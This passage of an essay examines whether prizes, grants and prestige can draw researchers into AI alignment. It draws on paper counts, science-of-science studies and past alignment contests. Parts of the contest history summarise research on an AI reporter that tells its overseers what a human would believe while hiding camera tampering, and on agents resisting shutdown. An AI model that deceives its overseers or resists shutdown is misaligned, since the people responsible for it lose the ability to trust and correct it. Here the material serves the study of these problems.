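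These surveys all measured how important or worrying people found a problem. None measured prestige directly, for example by asking researchers whether they would be pleased to see their best student go into alignment.

### Counting safety papers

Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of papers at NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the main conferences on language processing. They found about 600 safety papers in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Over the same period, papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) rose from about 900 to about 9,000, half of all the papers at these conferences in 2025.

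Safety papers therefore made up a larger share of conference papers but fell far behind papers on generative AI. There were about two safety papers for every three on generative AI in 2022 (600 and 900), and about two for every nine in 2025 (2,000 and 9,000).

The two categories in this ratio overlap. A paper on tricking a chatbot into giving dangerous instructions counts as both safety and generative AI, while a paper on whether a bank's lending software is fair may count only as safety. The ratio of 0.22 therefore does not mean that 22% of generative AI papers dealt with safety. Generative AI papers are also not the same as capabilities papers. Many come from people who studied translation or summarisation before 2022 and now use language models for the same work, so some of the tenfold increase comes from existing lines of research that adopted new tools.

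Chalkidis and Søgaard also defined safety very broadly in their count. They searched for words such as "harm", "risk" and "jailbreak", along with terms for fairness, toxic language and factual accuracy, but not for "alignment". Their count would therefore include a paper on racial bias in a hiring tool but might miss one on aligning a language model if its abstract mentioned no harm. They adjusted their search terms after looking at the results, but they had too many papers to check them all by hand, and they present the figures as a guide to trends.

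Other researchers have used different criteria to decide which papers to count. Silva had language models classify 69,290 papers by their main focus, using a definition close to the one in AI companies' safety policies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for keywords and had a language model check the matches. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, looked only at generative AI research from leading companies and universities.

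| Count | Papers covered | What counted as safety | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Leading machine learning and language conferences, 2022–2025 | Broad keywords, including fairness, toxicity and factual accuracy | About 600 (9%) in 2022; over 2,000 (12%) in 2025 |
| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | Aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems | 34 (0.5%) in 2020; 160 (1.5%) in 2023; 580 (4.0%) in 2024; 1,282 (6.4%) in 2025 |
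| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025, without NeurIPS and ICML in 2025 | Safety keywords, including robustness | 2,874 on safety alone and 609 on both safety and ethics, out of 102,329 |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from five companies and six universities, January 2020 to March 2025 | Making models safer or more reliable, before or after release | 1,178 of 9,439 (12%) |

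Silva's count is the most useful for alignment because it leaves out fairness and the general reliability of narrow systems. It also shows the fastest growth. The share of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and in 2025 safety overtook AI ethics, which had stayed between 5% and 7% of papers. Safety's share was still far below the 30% that some safety researchers had hoped for in 2022.

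These figures suggest that the ratio fell mainly because the broad definition included large, older subjects such as fairness, which were already well established in 2022. Subtracting the table's yearly counts from Silva's total of 2,182 safety papers leaves 126 for 2021 and 2022 together. The number of safety papers in this narrower sense, which covers aligning and understanding highly capable systems, must therefore have grown at least tenfold between 2022 and 2025, about as fast as generative AI papers did in the other count. The comparison is rough because the two studies cover somewhat different conferences.

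Some of that growth probably comes from the definition. Few systems counted as highly capable in 2020. A researcher who explained an image classifier's decisions that year would have been in Silva's category for reliability and explanation, but the same person doing similar work on a large language model in 2025 could count as a safety researcher. The classification was also less certain when it came to a paper's main concerns. A second language model's answers matched the first's 98% of the time on whether a paper might concern safety or ethics at all, but 85% of the time on whether this was one of its main concerns.

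### How much of it is a career in alignment

A count of papers does not show how many people have committed themselves to the subject. At the conferences they studied, Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 people who had written safety or ethics papers, but only 4,564 who had written more than one. Many of the others may have been students near the start of their careers or co-authors who helped with a single project, but many may also have seen safety as a good topic for just one paper.

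Much of the work also had obvious commercial value. Bao, Huang and colleagues report in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) that 82.9% of alignment publications in 2025 concerned general methods. These include RLHF, instruction tuning (training a model on examples of instructions and good responses) and direct preference optimisation (training a model on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model). Companies use all of these to improve their chatbots.

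The 82.9% figure is less reliable than it looks. It comes from keyword searches on Google Scholar, and the 2025 data run only through January. Bao and colleagues compared general methods with just three other categories: handling several objectives at once, representing people who disagree, and resolving ambiguity through interaction. They had no category for interpretability or for controlling systems that might be working against their developers. The result therefore shows only that papers on methods useful for products vastly outnumbered papers in those three categories. It is still a reason to be careful about claims that alignment is booming, because much of what people call alignment would have attracted researchers and money without any concern about catastrophe.

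Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons why researchers favour some safety topics over others. Companies have to obey laws on matters such as discrimination, and they want customers to trust their products. Some harms are easy to recognise in text, so researchers can build datasets and publish improvements quickly. Academics also tend to follow the companies, which have more money and computing power. This list is largely Chalkidis and Søgaard's own impression, but it fits the field's long preference for problems with a convenient metric. If they are right, safety research could grow a lot without changing what researchers admire.

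Acceptance at a leading conference carries some prestige because reviewers from the field have approved the paper. But the ten conferences in Silva's study accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. The counts also exclude rejected papers, so safety's share could have risen because reviewers thought better of it or because more people submitted safety papers. Conference awards are more selective, so they are better evidence of what a field admires.

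Citations reflect prestige better than paper counts do, since researchers decide whose work to cite. Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety and reliability research than any of the six universities, even though the universities together published about twice as many such papers. A student who wanted other researchers to notice her safety work had good reason to prefer a company.

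These citation counts do not show whether safety research had caught up with capabilities research inside those companies. Their papers may have been cited so often because the companies were already famous (the Matthew effect) or because other developers needed the methods. The study counts training with human feedback as alignment, and a paper on it may get thousands of citations from people who only want to build a better chatbot.

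### The Alignment Project

The clearest sign of demand for alignment funding is the response to the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. It launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million, and new partners later brought the total to £27 million. The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 and made 60 grants, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded.

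Those 800 applications to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project are mainly evidence that researchers want funding. The average grant was about £450,000, and the project also offers computing power and help from the institute's own researchers. Many academics would apply for that in any subject they could plausibly connect to their work. Growth in applications to MATS, a selective training programme for alignment researchers, is similarly hard to interpret, because a place there can lead to a good job.

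The list of winners is better evidence of the field's standing. It includes Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, economists with named professorships, who are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. People in their position have plenty of other things to work on and reputations to protect, so their willingness to take part suggests that established academics, at least outside computer science, no longer find alignment embarrassing. The funded projects also covered mathematics, learning theory and cognitive science. Because a fund like this draws on so many fields, it could increase alignment research without taking many people away from capabilities research.

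Some of the projects show again how hard it is to reward alignment research without also rewarding capabilities research. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford received a grant to study a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict how a model will turn out and steer it toward safer behaviour. They will also test whether a change to the model's design speeds up training and improves performance, which would be useful to capabilities researchers too. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back it.

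A single round of grants gives researchers little reason to plan a career around the subject. The UK AI Security Institute first expected to accept new applications in the summer of 2026, the date given in its *Our priority research areas*. It now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme that year, although it expects to offer other academic grants. More than 740 applications failed in the first round, and the Dutch grants suggest that many of those applicants may not try again.

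## What prizes and targeted grants did in other sciences

The Alignment Project is too new to show whether money can move researchers into a subject and keep them there. Other sciences have had prizes and targeted grants for decades, and several researchers have measured what happened afterwards. Topics usually grow faster after someone known for them wins a prize. But established scientists rarely move far from their earlier work, even for a lot of money, and those who do tend to have less impact.

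### Topics after a prize

A prize doesn't necessarily help its subject. Merton's colleague Harriet Zuckerman pointed out that scientists may take a prize as a sign that a topic offers good prospects, or they may conclude that someone has already done the best work on it and look elsewhere.

*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examines which happens more often, using data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The researchers linked each prize to every topic on which the winner had already published at least ten papers. This produced 11,539 "prizewinning" topics in 19 disciplines, about four per award, so many were subjects the winner was known for but not the one the jury had in mind.

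For each of these topics, Jin and colleagues found five others in the same discipline that had no prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. The topics had to match in every year on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of scientists publishing on the topic for the first time.

They then used difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups change. Suppose a prizewinning topic and its comparison topics each produce 100 papers in the year of the prize, and ten years later the prizewinning topic produces 210 while the others average 150. Anything that helped the whole discipline, such as new journals, should have helped all of them, so the method subtracts the comparison topics' 50 extra papers from the prizewinning topic's 110. The remaining 60 put the prizewinning topic 40% ahead of the others. Because topics differ so much in size, Jin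 and colleagues measured the gap in logarithms. The gap in papers after ten years was 0.335, which is also about 40% (e^0.335 ≈ 1.40).

| Measure | Lead of prizewinning topics ten years after the prize |
|---|---|
| Papers per year | 40% |
| Citations per year | 33% |
| Citations of the topic's leading scientists | 25% |
| Scientists who continued to publish on the topic | 55% |
| Scientists publishing on the topic for the first time | 37% |
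| Star scientists (the most cited 5% of the discipline) working on the topic | 47% |

The gap opened the year after the prize and had reached 17–30%, depending on the measure, by the fifth year. About 46% of the newcomers were publishing their first paper on any subject. So the prizewinning topics gained both beginners and eminent scientists, the two groups that advocates of prestige for alignment most want to attract. However, scientists counted as newcomers even if they wrote only one paper on the topic, and many people who have published on AI safety have also written only one paper about it.

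Results varied a lot around these averages. Only 60% of prizewinning topics grew more than their comparison topics, when about half would have done so by chance.

### Which prizes preceded the most growth

Topics grew most after prizes for recent work. Jin and colleagues measured recency by the years between the winner's first work on a topic and the prize. An increase of one standard deviation in recency (a typical difference between one prize and another) went with a 13.8% larger gap in new entrants and a 14.6% larger gap in citations. Uzzi suggests in Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon finds study* that a prize for recent research makes people expect a boom.

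Prizes that gave at least 85% of their awards to a single discipline were associated with a 5.3% larger gap in citations, while prize money was associated with a gap only 1.9% larger. Scientists often think more highly of single-discipline prizes than of general ones. For example, mathematicians generally consider the Fields Medal more prestigious than the US National Medal of Science.

*How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?* (Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird, 2022) also concluded that money matters less than prestige. This review for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a lot of AI safety research, found only a weak relationship between the size of a cash reward and the innovation that followed. It advised funders to focus on making a prize prestigious and visible.

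They also distinguished recognition prizes, which honour finished work, from inducement prizes, which reward whoever reaches a preset goal. The evidence for recognition prizes was stronger, and better than they had expected. They found only one study that established an effect of inducement prizes on innovation, and it used patents from nineteenth- and early twentieth-century England. Jin and colleagues' results may therefore be a poor guide to the contests for alignment ideas held since 2017, because those contests asked for new entries.

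These findings suggest that an alignment prize should go to recent work and wouldn't need to be expensive.

### Juries may choose topics that are about to grow

Jin and colleagues claim only that prizes and the growth of a topic go together, not that prizes cause the growth. Juries consist of experts, who often know that a method has started to work before the number of papers reflects it. Even if two topics had identical records for ten years, a good jury could tell which was about to grow quickly and choose it for the prize, though it would have grown without one.

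Two of the results make this explanation more plausible. First, the growth began within a year. That is very little time for a scientist to hear about a prize, learn a new subject and publish on it, so at least some of the first newcomers had probably started before the announcement. Second, the growth was largest after prizes for recent work, and a jury's ability to predict a boom would matter most for young topics.

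Some scientists may also have changed how they described their work more than the work itself. Jin and colleagues used a database that automatically assigns papers to topics based on their text, so a chemist who started mentioning a newly celebrated technique could count as a new entrant to that topic while doing much the same research as before. An alignment prize could easily have the same effect, since so much work can plausibly be described as alignment.

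Funding seems a less likely explanation. Jin and colleagues checked 2,853 of the topics against grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Prizewinning topics did not have more NIH funding than similar topics before the prize, and their funding stayed flat afterwards. This is weak evidence about other funders or other sciences, but it suggests that topics can grow after a prize without getting more grants.

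Prizes probably cause some of the growth. The estimates could be too low for the topic a jury meant to honour, because the study averages it with the winner's other topics. But juries may also choose topics that would have grown anyway, which looks like the bigger problem, so an alignment prize would probably attract fewer than 37% more newcomers.

A prize may also increase work on one topic partly by drawing researchers away from related ones. Kudymowa and colleagues cite evidence that prizes can worsen how scientists divide their attention. If a prize for one kind of alignment research mostly attracted people from another kind, the total amount of alignment research would hardly change.

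### What Fields medallists did next

To study how a prize affects its winners, the economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared the 52 mathematicians who had won the Fields Medal with contenders whose earlier work was about as good. The comparison is reasonably fair because, as Jin and colleagues note, the International Congress of Mathematicians, which awards the medal, has said that the winners were only a selection from a much larger group of equally important mathematicians.

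The medallists and the contenders published at similar rates until the award. Afterwards the medallists published less than the contenders, partly because they began to explore unfamiliar topics. They could take that risk because a few unproductive years do little harm to the reputation of someone who already has the field's highest honour.

This is awkward for alignment prizes, because a prize could free a leading alignment researcher to work on something else. It is more encouraging for recruitment from other fields. Bengio turned to safety after winning the Turing Award, and other people with secure reputations may also be unusually free to switch. But mathematicians can change topic without moving a laboratory or a large team, so researchers who would have to move one may behave differently.

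### The price of a new direction

Funders can also try to change what scientists study by offering money for work on a particular subject. The NIH mostly lets scientists propose their own projects, but it also issues calls that set aside money for narrow topics, such as treatments for opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used these calls to estimate how willing scientists are to change topics for funding.

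If scientists lost nothing by changing research direction, they would apply to whichever competition offered the better expected payoff. The extra applicants would lower everyone's chances there until the targeted and open competitions were equally attractive. If targeted competitions continue to offer a higher expected payoff, the difference measures how much compensation scientists need to change direction.

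Myers used software to score how similar each call was to a scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms they shared. The data covered more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in only about 5 of every 10,000. When a call was one standard deviation closer to the scientist's earlier work, applications per 10,000 pairings rose by 12 to 24, depending on the statistical model. One standard deviation more money raised them by only 2 to 5, so similarity mattered roughly three to nine times as much as money.

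Most of the response came from scientists who were already very close to the subject. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists most similar to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile, although a scientist at the 80th percentile is still a closer match than most.

In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, a 2019 summary, Myers estimated that a scientist would have to expect roughly $4 million in funding to change direction by 30%. That is more than the NIH awards under any of its common types of grant, and the calls set aside only $2–3 million each, usually for several projects. A 30% change is not unusual. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, whose likely next projects range from testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys to finding a new way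 to track genetic changes in viruses.

The $4 million figure may overstate the cost of drawing scientists to subjects they already like. NIH staff told Myers that they often issue calls to fill gaps in the research they fund, and a gap may exist because scientists find the topic dull or unpromising. Some of the money may therefore compensate scientists for working on an unattractive topic, which would make the figure a better guide to alignment in 2015, when the topic was less attractive, than to alignment now.

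To see how the grants affected winners, Myers also compared proposals of equal quality whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the aims of the call, but both effects faded after four or five years.

Myers found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. But a funder also has to choose the right target. Coburn notes in *Why researchers change direction* that biomedical funders have mostly targeted particular diseases, and that some diseases get much more money than others relative to the harm they do.

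Myers knew of no grant meant only to help a laboratory change its focus, since funders nearly always expect results from the work they pay for. The proposal to pay leading machine learning researchers to spend three months on alignment would come closer to such a grant, because they could learn the subject without having to produce a paper.

### The pivot penalty

Scientists have good reason to be cautious about changing direction. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Hill, Yin and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents to see how researchers fared when they did so. For papers, they measured the size of a change by comparing the journals a scientist cited in a new paper with those the scientist had cited before.

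The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. Of papers published in 2020, those closest to their authors' earlier work had about a 7% chance of being among the most cited 5% in their field, while those furthest from it had about a 2% chance. Hill and colleagues called this loss of impact the pivot penalty and found it in nearly every area of science. Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields?* (2025) briefly summarizes the results.

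Scientists whose work is going badly may be more likely to switch, which could make switching look more harmful than it is. But Hill and colleagues also found substantial penalties when unexpected events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, pushed scientists out of a subject or drew them into a new one. Weaker scientists switching more often is therefore unlikely to explain the whole penalty.

Newcomers may face this penalty because they don't yet know the subject and do worse work, or because they do equally good work that gets less attention since they are unknown in the new field. Citations alone can't separate the two causes. In alignment, public credit could help with the second problem, but the first requires training and good collaborators.

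### A professor and a student

A rough calculation shows what the penalty might mean for someone considering a move to alignment. Suppose a professor has spent ten years on image recognition, will write 20 papers in the next five years, and the figures for science as a whole apply to her. If she stays close to her earlier work, each paper has a 7% chance of being among the 5% most cited, so she can expect 1.4 such papers. If she moves to a part of alignment as far from her earlier work as the largest moves in the data, the chance is 2% and she can expect 0.4. A more ordinary move might leave her near the overall average of 5%, or one such paper.

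A prize for alignment research would barely change this. In Jin and colleagues' data, citations per paper were about 8% higher in prizewinning topics after ten years. If the professor's chance of writing a highly cited paper rose by the same proportion, it would go from 0.4 to 0.43. The prize might still affect her decision by making colleagues more impressed with the move, but she would still be giving up a highly cited paper.

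Money might not persuade her either. The Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000 is less than a fifth of Myers's estimate of $4 million. However, that estimate is for biomedical scientists, who may need a new piece of equipment costing more than $100,000 when they change direction. The professor could keep most of her computers and code, so she should need less money to switch.

It should be lower still for someone who already works on a related subject, such as learning from human feedback, and could move to alignment with little or no penalty. The NIH results suggest that such people would also be by far the most likely to apply for a grant.

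Suppose a second-year doctoral student has published one paper on image recognition and needs a year to learn about alignment. Doctoral students at top universities typically publish about two papers at leading conferences during their doctorate. At that pace, she would lose less than half a paper by spending a year without publishing.

The student's main risk is that she won't find a good supervisor, or that hiring committees won't value her papers later. Prestige could help with both, because it affects which subjects professors take up and which ones committees respect. This makes students a more promising audience than professors for a campaign based on recognition, though they will take longer to produce important work.

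### Five to ten years

Even if a prize causes all the growth that follows it, the growth may come too late. If an alignment prize came in December 2026 and alignment followed the average path in Jin and colleagues' data, it would be 17–30% ahead of similar subjects at the end of 2031 and 25–55% ahead at the end of 2036. A student who chose alignment because of the prize and started a doctorate in autumn 2027 would finish in 2032 or 2033.

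AI is moving much faster than this. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That change took six months, a tenth of the time prizewinning topics took to get 17–30% ahead. By the time the student graduates, AI systems may be doing most of the research she trained for, and companies may already have made the decisions that alignment research was supposed to inform.

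The comparison may be a little unfair to prizes. Machine learning researchers publish faster than most scientists, and their field can change direction quickly, as the growth in safety papers since 2023 shows. An award at one year's conference could influence what people submit the next year. Short timelines also make the temporary effect of the NIH grants less of a drawback, because if the next four or five years matter most, a grant only needs to change what someone works on for that long.

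AI could also make it easier to change direction. Part of the pivot penalty presumably comes from not knowing the methods and literature of a new subject, and a capable model can now supply much of that knowledge. A capabilities researcher who directs a team of AI agents could assign some of them to an alignment problem without first spending a year learning the field. Recognition would then matter most for the people who decide what the agents work on. Many of these people are established researchers at AI companies with high salaries and good reputations, so a prize or a grant would benefit them less than it would a student.

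## Prize contests for alignment ideas since 2017

People worried about AI have offered prizes for alignment ideas since 2017. Most were contests, in which organisers set a question and a deadline and paid for the best answers. An honour, by contrast, raises the standing of a person or a topic because other scientists hear who won and respect the jury. The prizes that Jin, Ma and Uzzi linked to the growth of scientific topics were closer to honours. A contest can pay well without raising anyone's standing, and a one-off payment is little help to someone choosing a career if potential employers have never heard of the prize.

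### The AI Alignment Prize

Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano launched the AI Alignment Prize in November 2017. Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, funded it. Entrants had to publish technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment, and a blog post was enough. The organizers received far more entries than they had expected and raised the prize money from the planned $5,000 to $15,000 (Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano 2018, *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*). Three more rounds followed.

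| Round | Dates | Entries | Awards | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 |
| 2 | January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 |
| 3 | April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 |
| 4 | July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 |

A summary on the forum LessWrong, where the organisers announced the results, gives the total as $50,000. But the four amounts in that summary add up to $60,000, as do the individual prizes, so the published total is probably a mistake.

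The fall in entries is a little smaller than it looks, because the figure for the third round counts people, some of whom submitted several posts. In announcing that round's results, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) wondered whether entrants had had too little time. They allowed five and a half months for the fourth round and limited each person to one entry. The organisers received ten entries and closed the prize.

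In the discussion of *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners* (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2019), one of the organisers said the prize had offered little money or prestige. He didn't think people would work for a chance of money unless the sum was absurdly large. He said the real solution was more prestige, but that this was hard "unless you have a stash of it somewhere". He also thought that falling entries made winning less prestigious, which reduced entries further. A reader objected that fewer entries also give each entrant a better chance of winning, so the number of entries should stabilise. This objection works best for people who want the money, because winning against fewer entrants brings less recognition.

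Other possible reasons were that the prize was no longer a novelty and that judging took up a lot of the organisers' time. One entrant suggested that about 30 people had tried alignment work once and given up after seeing how polished the winning entries were.

Most of the winners were not newcomers. Scott Garrabrant and Vanessa Kosoy, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies alignment, won three times each. Alexander Turner won twice, so the three had a share in 8 of the 17 awards. As far as one member of the LessWrong team could see, no winner had a full-time project outside alignment; they either worked on it already or had enough financial support to concentrate on it for the prize. He had not entered because he had a job and expected a winning entry to take him about a month.

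The prize still changed what some people did. Garrabrant said that without it, his winning post on how a measure can fail once people start optimising for it would probably have stayed an unfinished draft, and that writing the post got him publishing regularly. Kosoy said that without the prize she would probably have written the essay that won the third round much later or not at all, because she was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems. Another LessWrong user began working on alignment after the first round. He was confident that money wasn't the reason, and guessed that the prize had shown him that serious researchers wanted to hear from amateurs.

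The first prize in the second round went to Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter for a 67-page paper that was already in progress. A reader of the results that Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) published asked what the point was of rewarding work that would have been done anyway. Christiano answered that he wanted a world in which people doing good alignment work had plenty of money. He added that if only work inspired by the prize could win, every winner would have to make it look as if the prize had inspired them. This is a good defence of an honour like the Nobel Prize, which few people mind giving for discoveries that would have been made without it, but a weaker defence of a contest with $15,000 to spend and hardly any audience outside the field.

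Everitt said the recognition mattered more to him than the money. But the recognition came from a small group of people who already cared about alignment, and a capabilities researcher would have had little reason to notice it.

### The contest on eliciting latent knowledge

The next big contest had a much narrower question. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, using machinery too complicated for people to follow. The owners choose between its plans by looking at what it predicts the cameras will show. Some plans will look good only because somebody has tampered with a camera. The system has to account for the tampering to predict the picture correctly, so in some sense it knows a camera has been tampered with, and the owners would like it to tell them. They could train a second program, the reporter, to read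 the system's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. But they can only train it on cases where they know the answer. In those cases, a reporter that tells the truth gives the same answers as one that says what a human observer would believe. Their answers differ when the observer is fooled, which is when the owners need the truth.

Christiano and Xu worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit then about a year old. In January and February 2022, ARC offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to train a truthful reporter. It had already published a list of counterexamples, which are imaginary situations in which a training method would produce a reporter that misleads people. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge) says that a proposal could win without solving the whole problem, as long as it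 dealt with every listed counterexample and ARC had to think of a new one to break it.

One winner, Sam Marks, proposed using the fact that the world changes smoothly. Suppose a thief covers the camera with a screen showing the diamond, faster on each attempt, until the screen goes up between two video frames. A truthful reporter outputs "gone" every time, while one that imitates a human observer outputs "gone" until the screen goes up too fast to see, then abruptly switches to "safe". Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers jump when the world has barely changed.

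ARC's counterexample was a system whose internal description of the world isn't smooth. If the system stores facts as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters the description but greatly changes its meaning. The truthful reporter's answers would then have to change sharply, and the penalty could favour the other reporter.

This method partly avoids the difficulty of checking whether an idea would make a future system safer, because it is much easier to check whether a known counterexample breaks a proposal. The method still relied heavily on ARC's judgment of which situations were worth worrying about, and ARC admitted to making many fuzzy decisions and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest.

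The Alignment Research Center (ARC) received 197 proposals for its ELK prize, according to *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000. Several proposals contained ideas or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered.

Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board, wrote in *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (2022) that the contest existed mostly to find people ARC might hire. He warned readers that they would probably spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. Spending time that way was a sensible test of whether someone could do ARC's kind of research and would enjoy it.

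This contest attracted many more entries than the last round of the AI Alignment Prize, but the reason is uncertain. It offered more money, a clearer question and possibly a job, and the field had grown in the three years between them.

### The AI Alignment Awards

The AI Alignment Awards, a contest whose results came out in 2023, set two problems. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. The other was corrigibility, or how to build a system that lets people correct it or shut it down. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* advertised prizes of up to $100,000 but told entrants to expect $1,000 to $20,000 in most cases.

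The organisers received 118 submissions and gave seven final prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 each, along with some honorary mentions of $1,000. The final prizes totalled $61,000, much less than the largest single prize on offer.

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, won the most. He proved two theorems that together imply, roughly, that the more useful an agent is, the more situations in which it will try to stop people pressing its shutdown button or to get them to press it. The theorems rest on several assumptions about the agent's preferences, so he looked for one that a designer could safely drop. He suggested training agents to have no preference between being shut down at one time and at another, even if one of the options becomes slightly better. Nate Soares of MIRI, one of the judges, called it a great start but wanted a shorter version and more on what would follow from dropping the assumption.

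Some prizes rewarded a researcher's promise more than their results. Thane Ruthenis won $11,000 for a mathematical framework for goal misgeneralisation, although a judge wrote that the proposal wasn't particularly promising. The judge was impressed by how well Ruthenis understood part of the problem.

Machine learning researchers criticized the choice of judges. One found that the four judges had only one first-author paper at a leading machine learning conference among them. He thought his colleagues would conclude that the alignment community had hundreds of thousands of dollars but couldn't find one senior researcher willing to take its ideas seriously. Another warned that large sums, subjective criteria and an insular panel would look suspicious to established researchers, which could cancel out much of the benefit.

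The organisers replied that they mainly wanted people who had never done alignment research and had not designed the contest for established researchers. They also doubted that anyone could yet write precise grading rules for these problems. That is a reasonable answer for a contest meant to find talent, but the critics were right about prestige, because few machine learning researchers will admire someone for impressing judges they have never heard of.

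### What became of the winners

Several winners went on to successful careers in alignment. When Turner won his first prize in 2018, he was researching molecule design and spending perhaps five to ten hours a week on alignment. He later joined Google DeepMind as an alignment researcher. Marks was a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard when he won $20,000 from ARC, and later did safety research at Anthropic. Adam Jermyn, another of ARC's winners, was an astrophysicist, and he also moved to Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI when he won, later became head of ARC. Thornley had mostly published on population ethics, and continued to work on the shutdown problem after his prize.

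These careers don't show that winning a prize led people into alignment research. Turner had first developed his idea for an application to Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, so he was trying to enter the field before he won a prize. Anyone willing to spend weeks on an alignment contest is probably already thinking about working in the field, and the skills that win a prize also help people get hired. The money and feedback may have made the move easier, but the pattern could easily be a selection effect.

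ARC's results would allow a better test, comparing the later careers of people who won the smallest prizes with those of people who got honourable mentions. Bol and colleagues made a similar comparison between people who narrowly won and narrowly missed Dutch grants. Nobody seems to have done this for ARC's contest, and with a few dozen people it would only detect a large effect.

Some people also won prizes in more than one contest. John Maxwell and Abram Demski won money in both the AI Alignment Prize and ARC's contest, and Ruthenis won in both ARC's contest and the AI Alignment Awards. A team that included Ethan Perez, already a well-known safety researcher at Anthropic, won one of the seven final prizes in the Awards for a paper on using language models to test other language models. The contests found some new people, but they also paid members of a fairly small community for ideas they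 might well have had anyway.

All three were contests, although the AI Alignment Prize came to resemble an honour in some ways, because it often rewarded the best recent work by people who were already respected in the field. But it never had the publicity or standing of an honour, so its decline is only weak evidence against using honours to attract researchers. It more strongly suggests that creating an honour takes more than a few thousand dollars and a blog post.

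One reader of the final results suggested running two prizes. The first would aim to raise the field's prestige and would resemble well-known prizes in other sciences. The second would pay out whenever good enough work appeared, minus any salary or grant the researcher had already received for it. This would avoid the awkwardness of giving money to people who don't need it in order to encourage people who do.

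### New proposals in 2026

*AI safety prizes* (OscarD, 2026), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 July 2026, proposed paying for more safety research after it is done. According to the post, prizes work best when nobody can predict who will succeed, judges can easily check a solution, and the organisers can attract enough attention that winning improves a researcher's reputation. By these standards, the most promising subject was hardware rather than alignment. One example was a device that lets a data centre run existing AI models but not train new ones. A buyer can specify such a device in detail and test whether it works.

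OscarD was pessimistic about writing similar rules for alignment. One option was a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only when a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed that somebody had solved the problem. OscarD doubted that one huge prize at the end was best, because progress will probably come in many small steps. Alternatives included an annual prize and best-paper awards at leading conferences, but these would take up a lot of expert judges' time, and entrants might learn to produce what the judges liked instead of what was useful. Prizes can also discourage researchers from sharing early results, and people without savings can't work for months on the chance of winning.

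OscarD wanted interesting problems and famous endorsers to attract attention, and half-jokingly suggested a $1 billion "Amodei-Altman Alignment Award", named after the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI. Their names would get capabilities researchers to notice. But both men run companies whose systems alignment researchers need to be free to criticise, so some people would distrust any prize named after them. OscarD also suggested that AI company employees could supply the money while independent judges chose the winners. This would reduce the distrust but not remove it, because the award would still carry the two men's names.

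A commenter, Austin, replied on 3 August that a large prize fund matters less than people think. He said a popular blog's book review contest had been very good at finding talented writers, while some of Open Philanthropy's highly paid essay prizes had not been especially good. He also thought organisers underestimate the work of finding entrants and giving them quick feedback. He liked the idea of a "Nobel prize for ai safety", in which a trusted panel would choose the year's best work in technical research, policy and building the field. The main reward would be prestige, and the prize might also help outsiders understand what good safety work looks like. Chris Leong replied on 7 August that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

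Leong may be right, since a large sum gets a prize into the news before anyone has reason to respect it. But the money won't keep researchers' respect if the prize then goes to poor work, as Merton's remarks on the Nobel Prize suggest.

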